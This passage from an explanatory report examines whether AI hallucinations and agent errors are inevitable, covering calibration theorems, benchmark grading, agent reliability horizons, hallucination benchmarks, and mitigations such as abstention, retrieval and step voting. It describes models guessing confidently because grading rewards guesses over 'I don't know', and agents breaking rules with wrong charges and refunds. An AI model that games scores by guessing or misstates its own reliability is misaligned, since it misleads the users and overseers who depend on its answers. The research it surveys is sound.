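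A better training method cannot avoid this in general. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any training method and any fixed amount of data, some combination of correct answers and question distribution gives an expected error rate of at least one half. In the worst cases, the answers follow no pattern, so seeing some of them reveals nothing about the others. Real language has many patterns, and the researchers do not think practical models need such vast quantities of data, but they do not prove how much less would be enough.

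The theorem therefore refutes a bad argument, but it does not guarantee that a model will perform well. The diagonal argument cannot explain a high rate of hallucination, so if a chatbot hallucinates often, the cause must be its data or its training method.

### Facts that appear only once

A more relevant theorem gives a rate, and it depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) extends the idea to generated text. In the paper, a language model is calibrated if the claims it produces with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability, on average.

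They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They make conditions favourable to the model by assuming that the training text contains no falsehoods. They also assume that each document states at most one such fact, that false claims far outnumber true ones, and that the training data gives no hint about which unseen claims are true. They prove that, with high probability,

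hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The idea of measuring the share of facts seen once comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is then about 20%.

The same reasoning works for birthdays. Suppose the training text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of the birthdays in future text will then be absent from the training text. A calibrated model matches that proportion, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will also be absent. It can only guess those dates, and 364 guesses in 365 are wrong, so about 19.9% of the birthdays it states will be false.

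The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 800 statements were about 50 celebrities, 80% of the people in the text would appear only once, but the theorem's figure would still be 20%.

A thousand statements are too few for a guarantee, because the small terms shrink slowly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to cover prompts and replies of "I don't know". If 20% of the training examples are facts seen once, this later version guarantees that a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 7.7% of birthdays after a million examples, and on at least 18.9% after a billion. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound, which makes weaker assumptions, no longer guarantees any errors when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen claims.

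The theorem does not explain every hallucination. It gives no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala note that an academic paper's title usually appears in many places, including its authors' web pages and several indexes. So invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations, probably have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data.

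The theorem also does not cover a model that has lost its calibration. Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because training after pretraining can reduce hallucinations while making the model less calibrated. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

### Generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

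The 2025 paper extends the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of any kind. A model that generates only true statements must in effect reject the false alternatives, so a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also generate falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues make this exact with an imaginary test. Half of its items are true statements from the training distribution, and the other half are random plausible falsehoods. To sort them, use the base model's own probabilities. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. Then

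error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the model's miscalibration at that threshold.

The proof covers the two ways the test can misclassify a statement. If the test accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If the test rejects true statements, a calibrated model must still give the rejected group about the same share of its output as those true statements have in real text. But each true statement in the group has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so most of the remaining share goes to falsehoods. Adding the two cases gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each half of the test has only half the weight.

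Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone who never appears in its training data. One date is true and 364 are false. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects every date and misclassifies the half of its examples that are true. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

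The bound does not depend on predicting one word at a time or on a particular neural network design. It also helps to explain which errors disappear. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, and large models rarely misspell words. Other errors occur when a model is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and finds the single D.

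Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, a developer could lower the log-perplexity just by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down, and training normally makes such easy improvements. The pressure towards hallucination therefore comes from the same objective that makes the base model a good predictor.

But a system does not have to predict text well. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, though it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models".

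### Why guessing pays

If further training can remove hallucinations, something else must explain why finished products still have them. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded this way. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while a model that declines to answer gets zero. Under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

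They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's list of examples prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Answering with 80% confidence earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and answering with 70% confidence loses 0.2. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are equally good. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9, and a threshold of 0 is ordinary grading.

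OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. These are their scores per 100 questions under three penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 0 | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

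o4-mini scores slightly higher under ordinary grading, although it made nearly three times as many errors as the other model. Deducting more than about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. With a deduction of 1 or 3 points, both models score lower than a program that always replies "I don't know", although they might have abstained more if the instructions had mentioned a penalty.

Putting the threshold in the instructions also makes the grading fairer. If the penalty is secret, a model that guesses often does better under a lenient grader, and one that guesses rarely does better under a strict grader. A single model can do best at every threshold if it is told the penalty and adjusts its behaviour to match. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala proposes this ability, "behavioral calibration", as the remedy. Testers can check for it by comparing a model's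 error rates at different thresholds.

Guessing certainly raises scores under ordinary grading, but it is much less certain how far this explains why hallucinations persist. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, so the argument depends on developers choosing models and training methods that score well. Reinforcement learning could have a more direct effect, because when rewards depend only on whether an answer is right, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong guess.

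The new scoring rule would not be enough by itself, because a model also has to judge accurately how likely its answers are to be right. Suppose a model is 90% confident on questions that it gets right only 60% of the time. At t = 0.75 it would answer them all and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. OpenAI argues that recognising ignorance can be easier than finding the answer. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model that knows a little has a harder decision about whether to answer.

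Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as avoidable because a model that says "I don't know" states nothing false. OpenAI agrees, but accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Web search leaves fewer such questions, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The system with a database and a calculator proves that hallucination-free AI can exist, but not that such an AI could answer most of what people ask ChatGPT.

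### When a model's components disagree

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats an answer as the result of an auction inside the model, in which components with partial knowledge compete to influence the text. Ideally, the components would report their knowledge truthfully, every relevant component would take part, the answer would carry no more confidence than the components supplied, and it would be the best answer their knowledge allowed. Karpowicz adapts a theorem from the economics of auctions to prove that no way of combining the reports can meet all four conditions when the components compete over a fact they all hold.

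A second version deals with components that give probabilities for the next fragment of text. Suppose two components assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the fragment that actually comes next, and the model averages them to 0.7. The penalty for the averaged forecast is 0.36, which is lower than the components' average penalty of 0.40. Karpowicz treats this improvement as unearned confidence. If both components had assigned 0.7, there would be no difference.

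The paper's title is much stronger than its theorem. Hallucination here means excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer, and Karpowicz states that the result does not prove that an answer is false or that every model or query must fail. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how talks between two countries ended, and the model has information about the talks but not their outcome. It could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it does not know the outcome. Karpowicz accepts that this reply is truthful and uses the information the model has, and objects only that users may find it irritating.

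### Producing only true statements, or all of them

Another group of theorems concerns whether a learner that sees only valid text can ever stop producing invalid text. In this work, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, which could stand for the true statements about the world. The learner has a list of candidate languages. It sees strings from the real language one at a time, and after each it must produce a new string.

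In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that whenever the candidate languages are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some learner makes only finitely many errors. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that a learner often cannot identify the real language.

The learner can avoid errors by producing only what belongs to every candidate language that fits its examples. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the learner has seen 12, 18 and 30. Every candidate that fits these numbers contains all the multiples of 6, so producing those is safe. But if the real language is the multiples of 3, the learner leaves out 15 and 21. If it tries 15 and the real language is the multiples of 6, it has produced a falsehood. A later example, such as 3, would rule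 out the multiples of 6, but for most interesting collections of languages, no number of examples is enough to settle which language is the real one.

In those cases, a model that eventually produces only valid strings cannot also have full breadth, meaning the ability to produce every valid string it has not yet seen. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved this for a broad class of models, including all those that write one fragment at a time. If a model's possible outputs exactly matched the real language, a researcher could identify the language by checking which strings the model could produce. Gold and Angluin had already shown that identifying the language is impossible in these cases.

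Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can have both validity and full breadth for any countable collection if it also sees strings labelled as invalid. They suggest that feedback after pretraining, which shows a model what not to say, could be crucial for reducing hallucinations without narrowing what the model can say.

Even without such labels, the loss of breadth can be moderate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a result by Kleinberg and Wei in which a learner eventually makes no errors and still produces at least half of the real language, measured by density. No learner can guarantee more than half, because it isn't allowed to repeat the examples it sees, and those can make up the other half.

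Panigrahi and colleagues also studied learners that may go on making errors forever, but only at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they found a collection of languages for which that is the lowest achievable rate. For one collection, no learner can be sure of producing even a single valid string. All these examples need uncountable collections. If every language in a collection has a finite description, in words or as a computer program, the collection is countable, and a learner can eventually stop making errors. This guarantee is as remote from practice as the examples are, because it sets no limit on how long the learner may take.

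### Never zero, not rare, or avoidable at a price

The diagonal argument proves only that a program that has to handle every possible truth cannot avoid errors entirely. This supports the literal version of the claim about AI errors, but Suzuki's theorem shows why that version matters so little in practice.

The results on calibrated base models are stronger, because they prove that errors are not rare. They are the best mathematical support for critics, since the error rate can be 20% or more even when the training text is perfect. But they apply only to facts that follow no pattern and appear once or never in the training text, and only to models that still predict text as pretraining taught them to. Few people use such models directly.

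The other theorems are about errors that a developer can avoid, though each way of avoiding them has a drawback. A model that abstains leaves some questions unanswered. A learner that sees only valid text has to give up breadth, which it can regain by also training on labelled falsehoods, but someone has to label them. The Rote Memorizer would need an impossible quantity of correct data. Karpowicz's theorem leaves the developer a choice of drawbacks, some as minor as irritating a user.

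None of these theorems sets a minimum rate of false statements for a finished system that is allowed to decline to answer. They also do not show that such a system would be worth having. A pharmacist might want a system that answered only half of all questions but was almost never wrong, while most people planning a party would prefer one that guessed when it was unsure.

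## How reliable are current systems, and is reliability improving?

No theorem sets a minimum error rate for a finished AI system, so failure rates have to be measured. The results depend heavily on the length of the task and on whether the system must succeed once or every time.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n, which is why an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. Solving for n gives the longest task that the agent can complete with probability s:

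n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps for a 50% chance of finishing | Steps for an 80% chance | Steps for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An error rate of 1% would be excellent in an exam, but a system that makes errors at that rate on each step has only about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it would allow tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

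Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply this second point to the levelling-off debate. For the 50% horizon to keep doubling, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The first doubling takes a gain of 21 points and the last takes only 4, so a chart of accuracy on short questions would seem to show a slowdown.

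The formula assumes that an agent has the same chance of success at every step and never repairs a mistake. Real agents sometimes repair mistakes, so the formula can underestimate how often they complete a task. It can also overestimate this, because an agent's accuracy can fall as the task goes on.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues studied that fall in accuracy with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They first tested Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

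All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. If their accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, they would have had an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. But the accuracy of the best model, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even when both were near-perfect at the start.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong. The higher that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They suspect the cause is pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text plausibly, so a model given a record full of mistakes tends to make more of them.

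Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all correct, did worse when those answers contained errors. Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen models that wrote out their working were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may be the reason, since it rewards success instead of plausible continuation. For ordinary models, deleting the earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

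The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, GPT-5 makes about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro makes about one in 540. Even the largest models that answered without first working through the problem could not manage more than six words.

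Adding up a list is much simpler than most office work, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports another effect of length. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause.

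### Does an agent have a half-life?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a constant-hazard model for METR's results, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time. Under this model, the agent's success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. This half-life is the 50% horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

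Ord also used this to estimate the wait for reliable agents. He calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents would reach a 99% success rate on tasks of any given length about four years after they reach 50%. At METR's more recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be just under two years.

Ord judged that the model, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has two, but did not compare them formally. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 0.25 times the 50% horizon, compared with the predicted 0.32. That is a reasonable match, given the noise in the data and the dispute over how to calculate 80% horizons.

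A later analysis went against the model. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, a standard formula in studies of survival:

success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here t is the length of the task, λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and κ describes how the risk changes as the task goes on. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant risk, and a lower value means the risk falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the original hypothesis was probably wrong.

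If the risk of failure falls during a task, agents do better on very long tasks but worse on short ones, because more failures come early. With a κ of 0.6, the agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about two minutes instead of 35. Ord adds that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven of the models.

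The fits don't even show that risk falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, it would then succeed at 28% of four-hour tasks, but it succeeds at 45% because it still completes most of the easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that risk falls with time, although it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task.

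The evidence on improvement over time is clearer. METR originally estimated, in figures Ord quotes, that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, so by this measure reliability improved as fast as capability. Failures on tasks of a fixed length become steadily rarer. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent that fails at half of all one-hour tasks would fail at 29% of them after its horizon doubles once, 16% after two doublings and 8% after three.

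### Succeeding every time

A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to succeed on every run. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has the same average score as one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. But with five attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds every time on only 33% of tasks, while the second does so on 80%. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, requires five successes in five attempts on a data-analysis benchmark, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

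On METR's tasks, agents that repeat a task usually get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* also cites an analysis in which requiring agents to succeed in all four of four runs made the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. If the risk of failure had been constant within each task, the horizon would have become four times shorter.

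*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, gives a less favourable picture. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers. (τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but 24 contain errors.) Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

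The researchers calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Predictability measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, and safety measures how often and how badly it breaks rules. One metric, outcome consistency, averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because they wanted a measure that did not depend on accuracy.

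Accuracy rose considerably over those 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues call this "an industry-wide plateau", though a small rise over two years is better described as slow improvement.

Some kinds of reliability improved much more than others. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated and broke rules less often. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. But agents that could solve a task still often failed when they tried it again, and many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. On GAIA, the newest models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

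The overall score rose slowly partly because of how it is calculated. Outcome consistency counts for only one-ninth of it. Another two-ninths depend on whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources on every run, which may matter to an auditor but not to a customer waiting for a refund. A further two-ninths measure robustness to tool failures and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum. The safety score, which improved, isn't included in the total.

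The consistency score can also fall when a model improves. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.04. This may help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

These objections don't overturn the main finding, because outcome consistency was low for every model, and the leading models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. But the finding comes from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and a single agent program for each. Together with METR's data, it suggests that how far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on the kind of work.

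### How often do models state falsehoods?

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions, and models must answer from memory, without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

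so a question that the model answers correctly does not enter the calculation.

In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. At high effort, it was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort, so a model's tendency to guess can change with its effort setting.

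A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. It means that when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining or answering in part. How many falsehoods a user sees also depends on how much the model knows. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give both accuracy and hallucination rate for Grok 4 and GPT-5, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives them for GPT-5.5. The last two columns of this table follow from those figures:

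| Model | Released | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Wrong answers as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |

The hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is an estimate based on its accuracy and its net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-5.5 has the highest hallucination rate of the four, but it gave fewer wrong answers than Grok 4 or GPT-5 because it answered more questions correctly.

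On this test, factual errors have become much rarer. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the benchmark came out, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The best accuracy then rose from 39% to 57% in April 2026. It had reached 67% by September, when Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 first, and Fable 5.2 raised it to 79%. The true improvement is probably larger than these figures show, because the firm removed saturated questions in October, which lowered most models' net scores. The lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's April list was 17%, compared with 4% in the autumn.

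However, a low rate alone does not make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, presumably because it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. These figures also don't measure a chatbot's error rate in everyday use, because the questions are deliberately hard and many products let a model search the web.

Developers' own hallucination rates can be far lower than Artificial Analysis's. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. OpenAI also lowered the rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. The newer model hallucinates less in both sets of figures, but neither set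 can be compared with Artificial Analysis's rates without knowing which questions were used and what each rate is a percentage of.

### Are the errors random or systematic?

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a different fault from one that gives a different answer on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

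error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, the distance between its average answer and the right one. Variance is the random part, the scatter of its answers around their average. Suppose a model's code passes a check on 70% of runs, and each run scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average squared error is 0.30, of which bias accounts for (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and variance for 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. So 70% of the error is random. On a single check of this kind, the random share always equals the pass rate, so a high random share can simply mean that the model rarely fails.

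Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen models, on tests of science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. This is not only because models reason for longer on harder questions. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had more random error, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

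Larger Qwen models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The largest model in this comparison had only 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading models. METR's unanimous runs don't contradict this result, because they include every task on which an agent always succeeded.

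Whether an error is random affects how easily a developer can remove it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, the variance fell in proportion to group size, but the bias did not change. Repeated attempts therefore don't correct a model that is consistently wrong. They also do little to help once an agent has sent a payment or deleted a file, because it usually can't undo the action and try again.

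## Which engineering methods remove errors, and where do they stop working?

Like repeated attempts, the other methods remove only some errors. Saying that errors can or can't be engineered away therefore means little without specifying which errors and what removing them requires.

### Declining to answer

A developer can train a model to abstain by rewarding "I don't know" on questions it can't answer, or by deducting points for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. But Song, Shi and Zhao found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) that ordinary reinforcement learning cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable reversed much of that drop, with little loss of accuracy on answerable problems.

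A model that abstains when it is unsure usually gives fewer correct answers. Suppose a model is 95% confident on 60 questions and 40% confident on another 40, and its confidence is accurate. If it answers everything, it gets 73 right and 27 wrong. If it answers only when it is at least 75% confident, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong, so it avoids 24 errors but loses 16 correct answers. It would lose fewer if its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini suggest that the loss can be small, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention training.

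Artificial Analysis found in autumn 2026 that hallucination rates differed widely between leading models, so much of the models' guessing is probably due to developers' choices rather than a limit of the technology.

Abstention doesn't prevent errors that a model makes confidently. It is also awkward for agents, because an agent that declines one step usually holds up the whole task. If an agent stops to ask for help on 1% of steps, it will interrupt 63% of hundred-step tasks at least once.

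### Looking things up

Retrieval supplies facts so that the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Software searches the web or a collection of documents, copies the most relevant passages into the prompt, and instructs the model to answer from them. This helps most with the kind of arbitrary facts that Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers, such as a birthday that appears only once in the training text.

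Retrieval helps less when the model misreads the source. For example, a model can summarise an article that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and say that the tower is in Rome. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, calls this an intrinsic hallucination. Retrieval can also fail because the search returns the wrong document or the collection doesn't contain the answer.

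*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, measured the errors that remain when commercial legal research tools use retrieval. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, compared with about 17% for two of the tools with retrieval and about 33% for a third. One of the two better tools also gave incomplete answers more than 60% of the time, so its low error rate came with far fewer useful answers. Newer models probably do better, but a lawyer still has to read the cited case.

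### Voting on every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a small language model through more than a million consecutive steps without a mistake. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had to write out whole solutions, and their success rate dropped to zero soon after the puzzle went past five or six discs.

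Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt gave the overall strategy, the position of the discs and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The prompt did not include a long record of the model's earlier work, which Sinha and colleagues had found to cause further mistakes. For each move, the software repeated the call until one answer had k more votes than any other.

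Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. For any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence, with every right vote swapped for a wrong one, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Adding up all such pairs gives

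chance of a wrong winner = 1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k) ≈ ((1−p)/p)^k

where the approximation holds when the chance is small. For p = 0.99 and the 20-disc puzzle, the results are these:

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Expected wrong steps in the whole task | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 34% |
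| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead makes errors about a hundred times rarer, so a task a hundred times longer needs a lead only one vote larger. In the actual run, gpt-4.1-mini made an error on the order of once in a thousand steps, and a lead of 3 votes was enough.

Voting takes many model calls when the model is right only slightly more than half the time. At 60% accuracy per step, a 95% chance of a perfect run would require the winning answer to lead by 42 votes, which would take about 210 votes per step. Having each call produce many moves would raise the cost even more. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, two calls would almost never agree, and by the researchers' formula the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much as it does with one move per call.

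They also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate jumped to around 10% in responses longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused. Such responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The method needs a task that somebody can split into small, known steps. Nobody has a list of the correct steps for negotiating a lease, for example. The Tower of Hanoi is ideal for the method, and the prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program also solves the puzzle perfectly. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan, and they leave open how many important tasks people can divide this finely.

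The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one on every step, not just on average. Suppose that on each of ten steps out of the million, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of 3 votes to win, the wrong answer has a 77% chance of winning on each of these steps. Raising the required lead to 10 increases that to 98%. The real run had a few steps with unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one of them took 18 rounds of voting.

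### When the voters make the same mistake

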